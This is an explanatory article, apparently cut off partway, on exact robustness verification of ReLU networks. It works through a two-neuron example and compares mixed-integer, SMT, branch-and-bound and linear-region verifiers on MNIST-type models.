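# Exact robustness certification of ReLU networks: how complete verifiers are compared on MNIST-type models

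## What does it mean to certify a label within an epsilon ball?

Robustness certification tries to prove that a trained classifier gives the same answer for every small change to its input. The subject grew out of adversarial examples, which look almost identical to ordinary inputs but get a different label. Attack programs search for such inputs, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exist, because a better attack may succeed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) mentions several defences that seemed to work until researchers designed new attacks against them. A verifier instead takes a trained network, an input and a radius ε (epsilon), and tries to prove that every input within that radius gets the same label. An exact verifier decides whether this is true.

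### Scores, margins and balls

Most of this work concerns ReLU classifiers, which pass an input through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the results, adds a fixed bias to get a number z, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs z unchanged. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU and produces one score, or logit, per class. Write f_k(x) for the score of class k on input x. The predicted label F(x) is the class with the highest score. Ties need a convention, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) chooses the class with the smaller index.

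Suppose the network gives x the label y. At any other input x', the margin of y over a rival class k is

m_k(x') = f_y(x') − f_k(x'),

and the overall margin m(x') is the smallest of these over all rivals. While m(x') is positive, y beats every other class.

The epsilon ball around x contains every input within distance ε of x, and its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry. For an input with two entries, the l2 ball is a disc and the l-infinity ball is a square. For a 28-by-28 grey image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an l-infinity radius of 0.1 allows all 784 pixels to change at once by up to 0.1 each. An l2 radius of 0.25 allows one pixel to change by 0.25, or all of them to change by about 0.009 each (0.25/28),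 which is just over two of the 255 grey steps. Tjeng and colleagues also require every pixel of the changed image to stay between 0 and 1, which removes part of the ball because a black pixel, for example, can only get lighter.

Local robustness at x with radius ε now has a short statement, which Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, put as follows:

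for every x' with ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε, F(x') = F(x).

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as robust at x if and only if the minimum of the margin m(x') over the ball is greater than zero. This turns a question about infinitely many inputs into one minimisation. The condition differs from requiring the label y throughout the ball only at ties, where the margin is zero but a tie-breaking rule may still return y. Fromherz and colleagues count a point exactly on the boundary between two classes as a counterexample, while the formula of Tjeng and colleagues requires a rival to score strictly higher. On an ordinary boundary, the choice of convention changes the result at only one radius.

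Read literally, both statements require only that the network keep its predicted label, whether or not that label is correct. Tjeng and colleagues require every input in the ball to get the true label. A misclassified image therefore fails their test even at radius zero, but it can still pass the other one. For example, Fromherz and colleagues proved robustness for 86 of 100 Fashion-MNIST images on one 20-layer network, but 25 of those 86 were misclassified, so the verified robust accuracy (the share of images both correctly classified and proved robust) was 0.61.

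The distinction matters a good deal when reading a results table, but it hardly matters for the verifier's task. One run of the network at x gives the predicted label, and the verifier then checks whether that label holds over the whole ball. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether a given label holds throughout is as hard as deciding whether some single label does, up to polynomial factors.

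### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden neurons and two classes:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1)

A = h2 + 0.5

B = 2h1

At the origin, h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, so A = 1.5 and B = 0. The label is A, with a margin of 1.5. How far the input can move before B's score equals A's depends on which neurons are on.

If h1 is off, B is zero while A is at least 0.5, so the label stays A whatever h2 does. If both neurons are on, then

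A − B = (x1 − x2 + 1.5) − (2x1 + 2x2 − 1) = 2.5 − x1 − 3x2,

and the classes tie along the line x1 + 3x2 = 2.5. The remaining case has h1 on and h2 off. There A = 0.5, and B reaches it once x1 + x2 ≥ 0.75. But h2 is off only where x2 − x1 ≥ 1, and adding the two inequalities gives x2 ≥ 0.875. Any change of label in that part of the plane is therefore at least 0.875 away in either norm.

The line x1 + 3x2 = 2.5 is closer, at a straight-line distance of 2.5/√(1² + 3²) = 2.5/√10, or about 0.791, from the origin. The nearest point on it is (0.25, 0.75), where A and B both equal 1. In the l-infinity norm, the ball of radius r is a square on which x1 + 3x2 is at most 4r, so it first touches the line when r = 0.625. They meet at the square's corner (0.625, 0.625), where both scores are 1.5. Both neurons are on at both points, so the formula for that case applies.

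The network's exact radii at the origin are 0.791 in l2 and 0.625 in l-infinity. In each norm, the label is safe for any ε below the radius, and a counterexample exists for any ε above it. At ε = 0.7, the label is therefore safe in l2 but not in l-infinity, because the point (0.7, 0.7), where B = 1.8 exceeds A = 1.5, is inside the square but outside the disc. Exact verifiers do the same casework on a larger scale, some with a constraint solver and others by searching from one linear piece of the network to the next.

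### What a run can return

An instance is one question put to a verifier. In VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, an instance consists of a property, a network and a timeout (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The timeout is part of the definition because it affects which of five outcomes a run will have.

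| Outcome | What happened | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ("unsat", "holds") | The verifier proved that no counterexample exists | The label holds over the whole ball |
| Not robust ("sat", "violated") | The verifier found a counterexample | The label changes somewhere in the ball |
| Unknown | The verifier stopped by itself without a verdict | Nothing |
| Timeout | The time limit ended the run | Nothing |
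| Error | The program crashed, ran out of memory or met a layer it could not handle | Nothing |

The words "sat" and "unsat" confuse newcomers because the solver searches for a counterexample, so "unsat" means that none exists and the label is certified. In the 2026 competition, a correct verdict of either kind earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so one wrong verdict cancelled fifteen correct ones. The last three outcomes, including "unknown", all scored zero.

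A verifier is sound if its "robust" and "not robust" verdicts are always true. It is complete, or exact, if it is sound and, given enough time, decides every instance. Papers usually shorten "sound and complete" to "complete", as *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) notes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses a notation in which a verifier returns 1 if it proves robustness, −1 if it finds a counterexample and 0 if the run is inconclusive. A complete verifier never returns 0.

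Incomplete verifiers usually save time by computing a lower bound on the smallest margin instead of the margin itself. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) names interval arithmetic as the method that needs the least computation, but its bounds can be loose. In the small network, let both inputs range over [−0.5, 0.5], the l-infinity ball of radius 0.5. Then h1 lies between 0 and 0.5 and h2 between 0 and 2, so A is at least 0.5 and B at most 1. The resulting lower bound on the margin is −0.5, which does not prove robustness, although the true minimum is +0.5 and the network is robust. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic lets h1 and h2 take their worst values together, which no single input can produce. Around the origin, it can certify radii up to about 0.417, two thirds of the exact 0.625.

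A verifier can lack soundness or completeness without lacking both. Fast Geometric Projections, the algorithm of Fromherz and colleagues, is sound but incomplete. Its verdicts are correct, but it sometimes returns "unknown". SobolBox, a 2026 competition entry, has the opposite weakness. It samples and optimises over inputs, and reports "unsat" when the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. An unsampled input could still break the property, so its developer rightly describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

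A complete verifier is guaranteed to resolve every instance only if it has unlimited time. Under a time limit, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, it behaves like an incomplete verifier and resolves only some instances. Raising the limit will let it resolve more of them, but won't help a method that has already stopped with "unknown". Soundness also comes with a caveat, because it is proved for the algorithm, while the tool is code running in finite-precision arithmetic. Troxell and colleagues found problems with numerical tolerances and an implementation bug in widely used verifiers.

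### Why exact answers are costly

Two hidden neurons gave four on/off combinations to check. With n neurons there can be up to 2^n, which is more than 10^18 for a network with 60 hidden neurons. Most of these combinations never occur inside a small ball, and practical verifiers rely on this. Tjeng and colleagues credited much of their verifier's speed to neurons that provably stay on, or stay off, over the whole ball. In the worst case, a verifier may still have to check exponentially many combinations.

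Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. If one exists, a short certificate lets us confirm this quickly, but no known algorithm decides the question in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The result goes back to the 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues that introduced Reluplex, an early exact verifier. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof, which relied on guessing an input and running the network on it, without showing that a suitable input could have a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the on/off state of each neuron. Once those states are fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program finds a counterexample or rules one out in polynomial time. The only hard part is therefore choosing the states, and if the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound,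 the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time. Without such a bound, it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and the complementary problem, deciding whether the network is robust, is coNP-complete. Wurm proved the latter in 2024 for the l-infinity norm. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but there may be no comparably short proof of robustness. Wurm also showed that the l2 version is at least as hard, but the proof of the matching upper bound needs a ball with flat sides, so it does not extend to l2.

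*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why exact verification is hard by building a ReLU network from a 3-SAT formula. 3-SAT is the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether one assignment can make every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three true-or-false statements with "or". For a formula with m clauses, the network has one hidden layer with four ReLUs per clause. Its highest output over all inputs between 0 and 1 is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false, so the output reaches m/3 only if the formula has a solution. These inputs form an l-infinity ball of radius 0.5, so a fast exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas in a similar way, half of them satisfiable, to test whether verifiers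 return the right verdict.

Soltanalian's main theorem shows that, even after small random noise is added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on all networks of this kind, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. Very narrow networks are hard too. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for ReLU networks with a single input and layers only four neurons wide. Even approximating the radius is hard, at least in the l1 norm (the sum of all pixel changes). *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that no efficient algorithm can approximate it within a factor of about ln n for n neurons, unless P = NP.

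These are all worst-case results. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and only experiments can show how long a verifier takes on a real classifier.

### MNIST and the names of the models

Those experiments needed a task that people recognised and networks small enough for exact methods to finish. MNIST met both needs, since it was familiar and networks with a few dozen hidden neurons can already classify its digits reasonably well. The dataset contains handwritten digits in ten classes, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a 28-by-28 grid of grey values from 0 to 255, which experimenters commonly rescale to between 0 and 1. Fashion-MNIST keeps the format and replaces the digits with items of clothing, so a verifier set up for one dataset runs on the other with almost no changes.

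Weng and colleagues reported in 2018 that Reluplex could take hours to verify a single data point on a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, and judged it computationally infeasible on even a small MNIST classifier. Tjeng and colleagues, using a different exact method, were the first to compute the exact adversarial accuracy of an MNIST classifier under bounded l-infinity changes to the input. At ε = 0.1, they found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the classifier robust on the rest.

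Researchers still use MNIST. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) runs robustness queries on the first 100 MNIST test images, as *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) did. But verifiers now attempt larger models too. The 2026 competition includes MNIST classifiers in several benchmarks, along with an image network with 138 million parameters. MNIST-type models remain useful because several exact tools can finish on the same instances, which allows their answers and running times to be compared.

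Papers name these models by dataset and shape. Fromherz and colleagues use "mnist20x3" for a network trained on MNIST with 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons each (60 ReLUs in all), and "fmnist" for Fashion-MNIST. Others put the number of layers first. A "7x250" network in the competition has seven layers of 250 neurons, and Tjeng and colleagues write MLP-2×[200] for two layers of 200.

A network's shape is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify unless one also knows how the network was trained. Fromherz and colleagues mark the training method with symbols. A name without a symbol means adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. An asterisk means maximum margin regularization and a dagger means ReLU stability training, both of which make a network easier to verify. With a limit of 120 seconds, their algorithm timed out on 37 of 100 images for the unmarked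 mnist40x3, which has 120 hidden neurons, but on only one of 100 for a Fashion-MNIST network with an asterisk and 800 hidden neurons.

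## How do verifiers decide by solving constraints?

Training can change the difficulty this much because it changes the number of unstable neurons, which make exact verification hard. An unstable neuron is a ReLU that the computed bounds allow to be on at some points in the epsilon ball and off at others. A stable neuron is either on or off over the whole ball, so a verifier can replace its output with its input z if it is on, or with zero if it is off. If every neuron were stable, a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, could find the smallest margin over an l-infinity ball.

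Solver-based verifiers write down the conditions that a counterexample would have to meet and look for values that meet them all. For the small network with two hidden neurons, at an l-infinity radius of 0.6 around the origin, the conditions are:

−0.6 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.6 and −0.6 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6

z1 = x1 + x2 − 0.5 and h1 = ReLU(z1)

z2 = x1 − x2 + 1 and h2 = ReLU(z2)

2h1 ≥ h2 + 0.5

The last line requires B to score at least as high as A. If some set of values meets every condition, its x1 and x2 are a counterexample. If none does, the network is robust. With ten classes, the last line becomes "at least one rival scores as high as the label", and verifiers either encode all the rivals in one search or run a separate search for each.

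### One split by hand

Interval arithmetic puts z1 between −1.7 and 0.7 and z2 between −0.2 and 2.2, so both neurons are unstable. A is at least 0.5 and B is at most 1.4, so the margin is at least −0.9. This bound is inconclusive because the true minimum could be on either side of zero.

The verifier then splits on h1, treating "h1 off" and "h1 on" as separate problems. With h1 off, B is zero and A is at least 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.5.

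With h1 on, x1 + x2 is at least 0.5. Neither input can exceed 0.6, so each must be at least −0.1. Then z2 is at least −0.1 − 0.6 + 1 = 0.3, so the split has made h2 stable as well. With both neurons on, the margin is 2.5 − x1 − 3x2, and its smallest possible value is 2.5 − 0.6 − 1.8 = 0.1.

The two branches cover the whole ball and both bounds are positive, so the network is robust at radius 0.6. The bound of 0.1 is also exact, since A = 1.5 and B = 1.4 at the corner (0.6, 0.6). One split was enough, although two neurons have four on/off combinations. Mixed-integer programming, satisfiability solving, and branch and bound with fast linear bounds can all reach this split in different ways.

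### Mixed-integer programming

MIPVerify, the verifier built by Tjeng and colleagues, passes the conditions to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. The only conditions that don't fit this form are the ReLUs. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, MIPVerify adds a binary variable a, which is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on, and four inequalities. For h1, with bounds −1.7 and 0.7, they are:

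h1 ≥ 0

h1 ≥ z1

h1 ≤ 0.7a

h1 ≤ z1 + 1.7(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h1 = 0, and the second then requires z1 ≤ 0. The fourth has no effect, because z1 is never below −1.7. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h1 = z1, the first requires z1 ≥ 0, and the third has no effect. The encoding therefore reproduces the ReLU exactly.

The bounds must be computed first because they appear in the inequalities. MIPVerify starts with interval arithmetic, which is exact for the first layer because the pixels vary independently. The intervals become looser in deeper layers. If they don't determine the sign of a neuron's input, MIPVerify solves linear programs for tighter bounds, stopping as soon as it can show that the neuron is stable and therefore needs no binary variable.

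The solver then relaxes the problem by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. This replaces the ReLU with a triangle, in which h1 can take any value from max(0, z1) up to the line 0.7(z1 + 1.7)/2.4. On the small network, the relaxed minimum of the margin is about −0.317, which is better than the −0.9 from intervals but still negative. The solver finds this minimum at the point (−0.4, 0.6), where a = 0.583 and h1 = 0.408, although the real h1 there is 0. It then has to split on h1 by trying a = 0 and a = 1 separately, which gives minimum margins of 0.5 and 0.1.

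An l-infinity ball suits this method because it can be written as two linear inequalities per pixel, which keep the change between −ε and ε. An l2 ball is a single quadratic inequality that limits the sum of the squared changes to at most ε². No finite set of linear inequalities can replace it exactly, because the ball's surface is curved. The solver must therefore handle a quadratic constraint together with the binary variables.

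To find the nearest counterexample instead of fixing a radius, Tjeng and colleagues minimise the squared distance, which moves the quadratic expression into the objective. The constraints are then linear, but the problem still needs a solver for mixed-integer quadratic programs. Neither version adds binary variables. Interval bounds are also looser for l2. Over a disc of radius 0.6, the maximum of z1 is −0.5 + 0.6√2, or about 0.349, but intervals for x1 and x2 give an upper bound of 0.7 because they cover the whole square around the disc.

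### An exact error rate on MNIST

Tjeng and colleagues used MIPVerify to compute an exact adversarial error of 4.38% for an MNIST classifier at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, which they reported in a later version of their 2017 paper. The network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 100 neurons and a total of 4,804 ReLUs, and was trained with a method designed to make robustness provable. They ran all 10,000 test images on eight virtual processors with the commercial solver Gurobi, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. MIPVerify decided every image, taking 3.52 seconds on average and about ten hours in total.

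Before this, the error was known only to lie between 4.11%, the share of images for which an attack found counterexamples, and 5.82%, the share that the best earlier certificates left unproved. The exact figure includes the 1.89% of images that the network misclassified without any change.

The run was possible because so few neurons were unstable. On average, MIPVerify proved 4,683 of the 4,804 ReLUs stable and needed binary variables for only 121. For more than 95% of the images, the solver reached a verdict without branching. A second network with the same architecture, but with ordinary adversarial training, had 546 unstable neurons per image. Verifying it took an average of 136 seconds per image, and enough images timed out that its error is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%.

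The details of the encoding mattered just as much. Tjeng and colleagues removed one optimisation at a time on the first network. When they computed neuron bounds over all valid images instead of over the epsilon ball, the average time rose from 3.52 to 58 seconds. When they replaced each pair of bounds l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, it rose to 4,598 seconds. When the free solver GLPK replaced Gurobi, the same verifier could show only that the error was between 3.50% and 7.30%.

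Tjeng and colleagues also reported that MIPVerify was roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. That comparison used a different task, finding the smallest l-infinity change that makes a network give an MNIST digit a chosen wrong label, and the networks were small and trained without robust training. They took Reluplex's times from the 2018 paper by Weng and colleagues rather than running it themselves. Hardware differences could shift the ratio somewhat, but probably can't explain a factor of 100 or more.

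### Satisfiability solving

Reluplex searches for a counterexample without minimising anything. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a type of solver that combines a search over yes/no choices with a solver for some kind of arithmetic.

Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input z and one for its output h, and at first allows them to disagree. It then repeats these steps:

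1. Use simplex to bring every variable within its bounds while keeping all the linear equations true. If this is impossible, the current branch contains no counterexample.
2. Look for a ReLU whose h differs from max(0, z). If there is none, the current values are a counterexample.
3. Repair one such ReLU by changing its z or its h, which may push other variables out of bounds, and go back to the first step.
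4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split on it and search the "on" and "off" cases separately.

On the small network, a run could start from x1 = x2 = 0, with h1 = 0.25 and h2 = 0. These values satisfy the score condition 2h1 ≥ h2 + 0.5 and every other linear condition, but they violate both ReLU constraints, since z1 = −0.5 requires h1 = 0 and z2 = 1 requires h2 = 1. Setting h1 to 0 breaks the score condition, and simplex can restore it only by raising h1 to at least 0.25 again. The search could repeat these steps forever, which is why Reluplex counts repairs.

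The verifier splits on h1 and rules out both cases. With h1 off, the condition on the scores requires h2 ≤ −0.5, which no ReLU output can satisfy. With h1 on, the tighter bounds imply that h2 is on too, and the condition becomes x1 + 3x2 ≥ 2.5. The left side is at most 2.4 within the ball, so the answer is "unsat" and the network is robust.

Repairs can also succeed without any split, as in an example from Katz and colleagues where Reluplex finds a satisfying input for a network with two hidden neurons. When Reluplex does have to split, each split tightens the bounds on other neurons and may make them stable. In their experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the rest. Reluplex also analyses conflicts, so if it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

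Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple queries, Gurobi solved three, and none of the four general SMT solvers solved more than two. Gurobi was fast when it could avoid splitting cases, but otherwise it timed out. Tjeng and colleagues succeeded with the same solver because they gave it much smaller input regions and tight bounds on each neuron, so it rarely had to split.

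Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a from-scratch re-implementation of the Reluplex procedure with its own linear programming engine, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). Current versions also propagate linear bounds through the network, a technique central to alpha,beta-CROWN.

### Branch and bound with fast linear bounds

alpha,beta-CROWN avoids solving a linear program for every branch. It first attacks the network, because one counterexample ends the search. The attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a point in the ball, takes small steps that lower the margin, and moves the point back whenever it leaves the ball. This step does a lot of the work. In experiments on four sets of image-classification instances, Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, found that the attack accounted for every "not robust" verdict that alpha,beta-CROWN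 returned.

If the attack fails, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines, then substitutes these lines one at a time, working backwards from the scores to the input. The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over an l-infinity ball is quick to calculate, because it occurs when each pixel changes as much as the ball allows in the direction that lowers the function.

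The "alpha" in the name refers to the slope of the lower line. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(z), so the verifier is free to choose the slope that gives the best bound. In the small network, the margin h2 + 0.5 − 2h1 needs a lower line for h2 and an upper line for h1. The upper line is the top of the triangle, 0.7(z1 + 1.7)/2.4, so the margin is at least

α(x1 − x2 + 1) + 0.5 − 0.583(x1 + x2 + 1.2).

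With α = 0, the minimum over the ball is −0.9, the same as the interval bound. With α = 1 it is −0.4, and with the best slope, α = 0.583, it is −0.317. On this network, optimising the slope gives the same bound as the full linear program, without the need to solve one. alpha,beta-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, which runs efficiently on graphics processors.

The bound is still negative, so the verifier splits on whether h1 is off or on. With h1 off, the bound is 0.5. With h1 on, h1 equals z1, and choosing α = 1 for h2 gives a bound of 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so neither branch needs another split.

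The "beta" tightens a loose bound that arises if the verifier splits on h2 first. In the branch with h2 off, A = 0.5, and the linear bound is 0.5 − 0.583(x1 + x2 + 1.2). Its minimum is −0.9, at the corner (0.6, 0.6). But z2 = 1 at that corner, so h2 is on there and the corner lies outside the branch. To use this fact, the verifier adds the term βz2, with β at least zero. Everywhere in the branch z2 ≤ 0, so the term can only lower the expression, and the minimum over the whole ball is still a valid bound. At the corner the term is positive when β > 0, and the best choice, β = 0.583, raises the bound from −0.9 to −0.317.

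*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) introduced this method and reported that it made branch and bound up to three orders of magnitude faster than versions that solve linear programs. Part of the gain comes from using a graphics processor to bound many branches at once.

### Three versions of one search

The verifier needs one split on the small network if it splits h1 first. If it splits h2 first, the best linear bound is −0.317 in both branches, so it has to split again or recompute the bounds on h1. The choice of neuron therefore matters as much as the quality of the bounds.

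*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2018) showed that existing exact verifiers, including Reluplex, were special cases of branch and bound. This optimisation method keeps a list of subproblems and computes a lower bound on the minimum of each. To check robustness, it discards any subproblem whose lower bound on the margin is positive and splits the others. It stops when the list is empty, which proves robustness, or when it finds an input with a negative margin. The search must end, because a subproblem with no unstable neurons left is linear and can be solved exactly.

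In this framework, a verifier is defined by how it bounds a subproblem, how it splits one, and how it chooses the next one. Mixed-integer solvers such as Gurobi also fit this framework, since they run branch and bound on the binary variables. The table compares the three methods on the small network before any split.

| Method | How it bounds a subproblem | How it chooses a split | First lower bound on the margin |
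|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Linear constraints, with each unstable output capped at its upper bound | A ReLU that has needed five repairs | −0.9 |
| MIPVerify | Linear program with the triangle relaxation | The solver's own rules for binary variables | −0.317 |
| alpha,beta-CROWN | Optimised straight lines | A score for each unstable neuron | −0.317 |

Reluplex only checks whether the relaxed constraints have a solution, so it never computes the −0.9 in its row. That value is the smallest margin its constraints allow, and it shows how much weaker they are than the triangle constraints.

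In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, a longer version of this work, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) used the framework to design better verifiers. One idea was to split the input region instead of a neuron, for example by halving the range of x1. This tightens the bounds in every layer and works well with five inputs, but an MNIST image has 784. For images they preferred to split on neurons, and they proposed a formula that quickly estimates how much each candidate split would raise the lower bound.

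Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, group the methods differently. They class Reluplex and Marabou as methods that abstract the network itself, and alpha,beta-CROWN as one that abstracts the values of its neurons. The distinction has some basis in how the tools work internally, but both kinds split unstable ReLUs into on and off cases, which can produce exponentially many cases to check.

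### What the solvers of 2025 and 2026 add

Current verifiers combine these methods. In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the alpha,beta-CROWN team describes using its own bounds inside a mixed-integer program for smaller networks. NeuralSAT combines linear bounds with clause learning, in which a solver records the choices behind each contradiction so that it never repeats them. Another entry, SuperSimple, is designed to stop after the attack and the first bounds, returning "unknown" if they don't settle the instance. This makes it a useful baseline for measuring what splitting adds.

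Much of the recent progress comes from reusing what one branch has revealed in the rest of the search. One way to do this is with a cutting plane, or cut, an extra linear inequality that tightens the relaxed problem without removing any real counterexample. Mixed-integer solvers have long relied on cuts, but fast linear bounds couldn't use them in general form until *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), which took its cuts from a mixed-integer solver. alpha,beta-CROWN now also derives cuts from its own search, with a method called BICCOS. Suppose it has proved that no counterexample exists with neurons 1 and 2 on and neuron 3 off. Writing a1, a2 and a3 for their on/off variables, it adds

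a1 + a2 − a3 ≤ 1.

Of the eight on/off combinations, only the one already ruled out violates this inequality. The cut applies everywhere in the search, including branches that have not yet split on those neurons.

Marabou uses a related method, PICID, which first finds the splits that a contradiction depends on. When linear constraints have no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction. In the "h1 on" branch of the small network, adding x1 ≤ 0.6 to three times x2 ≤ 0.6 gives x1 + 3x2 ≤ 2.4, which contradicts the required x1 + 3x2 ≥ 2.5. Any split that contributes nothing to such a sum can be left out of the cut, and the shorter cut rules out more combinations.

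Cuts of this kind record only what the search has already found, whereas Davis and Wu's method looks for new facts before the search begins. It fixes each unstable neuron on and then off, running a quick round of bound tightening each time. If one setting is impossible, the neuron must have the other. If a setting forces a second neuron on or off, the verifier stores that implication as a lemma.

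In the small network at radius 0.6, one such lemma is that h2 is on whenever h1 is on. A verifier with this lemma never needs to examine the combination of h1 on and h2 off. In larger networks, a satisfiability solver combines thousands of such lemmas and discards contradictory branches before the verifier computes bounds for them.

The lemmas also shorten cuts. If neuron 1 being on implies that neuron 2 is on, the cut above reduces to a1 − a3 ≤ 0, which rules out twice as many combinations. Davis and Wu added the method to Marabou and alpha,beta-CROWN, and both verifiers proved more instances robust. On MNIST, Marabou proved 137 instances, up from 102, though the extra probing took 19% of the running time on average. Probing time per instance had a median of 38 seconds and a maximum of 492.

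Liao and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that extra time often helps branch and bound very little. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, raising alpha,beta-CROWN's time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of images it verified from 33% to only 40%. Each further split can double the number of branches, so even 200 times as much time allows few additional levels of splitting.

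One method uses mixed-integer programming but gives binary variables only to the unstable neurons that matter most, keeping the triangle relaxation for the rest. With K binary variables, the solver has at most 2^K cases to check, however large the network is. The method solves one or more of these small problems for each neuron, working layer by layer so that tight bounds from one layer improve the bounds in the next.

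To choose the neurons, it solves the fully relaxed problem once and scores each neuron by the gap between its relaxed and true ReLU values, multiplied by its weight in the margin. In the small network, h1 is 0.408 in the relaxed solution, but its true value is zero. Its weight is 2, so its score is about 0.817. The relaxed and true values of h2 are both zero, so its score is zero. A single binary variable for h1 raises the bound from −0.317 to the exact minimum of 0.1.

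Liao and colleagues prove that the score never underestimates the improvement from adding one binary variable, so adding one for a neuron with a score of zero brings no improvement on its own. In a test on one image, their scoring needed about a sixth as many binary variables as an earlier rule to reach the same accuracy. The full verifier first runs alpha,beta-CROWN briefly to solve the easy instances, then passes the rest to this method. Leaving some neurons relaxed makes this last stage faster but incomplete, because a negative final bound does not prove that a counterexample exists.

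Verifiers can also save time by checking several images together. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extends the MIPVerify encoding to several epsilon balls at once. Its verifier, BaVerLy, groups images that switch similar sets of neurons on and off, analyses each ball separately up to a middle layer, and then analyses the group together. If the joint proof succeeds, every ball in the group is robust. If it fails, the solver identifies one suspect ball, which BaVerLy checks alone while the others stay together, so the verifier remains exact. On MNIST and the colour-image dataset CIFAR-10, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times faster than verifying the balls one by one.

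## How do verifiers decide by searching linear regions?

A geometric search starts at the input and works outward through the network's linear regions until it has covered the epsilon ball or found a change of label. Constraint solvers instead start with the whole ball and split it into cases. The geometric search can ignore on/off combinations of ReLUs that occur only far from the input.

### How ReLUs cut up the input space

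A neuron in the first hidden layer computes z from the input by a linear formula, so the input points where z = 0 form a flat surface. With two input dimensions this surface is a line, and with 784 it is a hyperplane, or "plane" for short. The neuron is active on one side of the surface and inactive on the other. For a neuron in a later layer, the surface bends wherever it crosses the surface of an earlier neuron, because the formula for z changes there.

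These surfaces divide the input space into activation regions. Within a region, every neuron keeps its state, so each score is a linear function of the input. Each region is convex because it is the set of inputs that satisfy one linear inequality per neuron.

In the small network, h1 switches between off and on at the line x1 + x2 = 0.5, and h2 does so at the line x2 − x1 = 1. The two lines cross and form four regions. All distances in the table are l2 distances from the origin, which lies in the region where h1 is off and h2 is on.

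| States of h1, h2 | A − B in the region | Distance to the region | Distance to the full line A − B = 0 | Distance to the part of that line inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, on | 1.5 + x1 − x2 | 0 | 1.061 | The line misses the region |
| on, on | 2.5 − x1 − 3x2 | 0.354 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| off, off | 0.5 | 0.707 | No such line | No such line |
| on, off | 1.5 − 2x1 − 2x2 | 0.791 | 0.530 | 0.884 |

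In the bottom row, the full line is 0.530 from the origin at its closest point, while the part inside the region is 0.884 away. An exact search uses the distance to the part inside the region. Fast Geometric Projections (FGP) uses the distance to the full line instead, a shortcut that makes it fast but incomplete.

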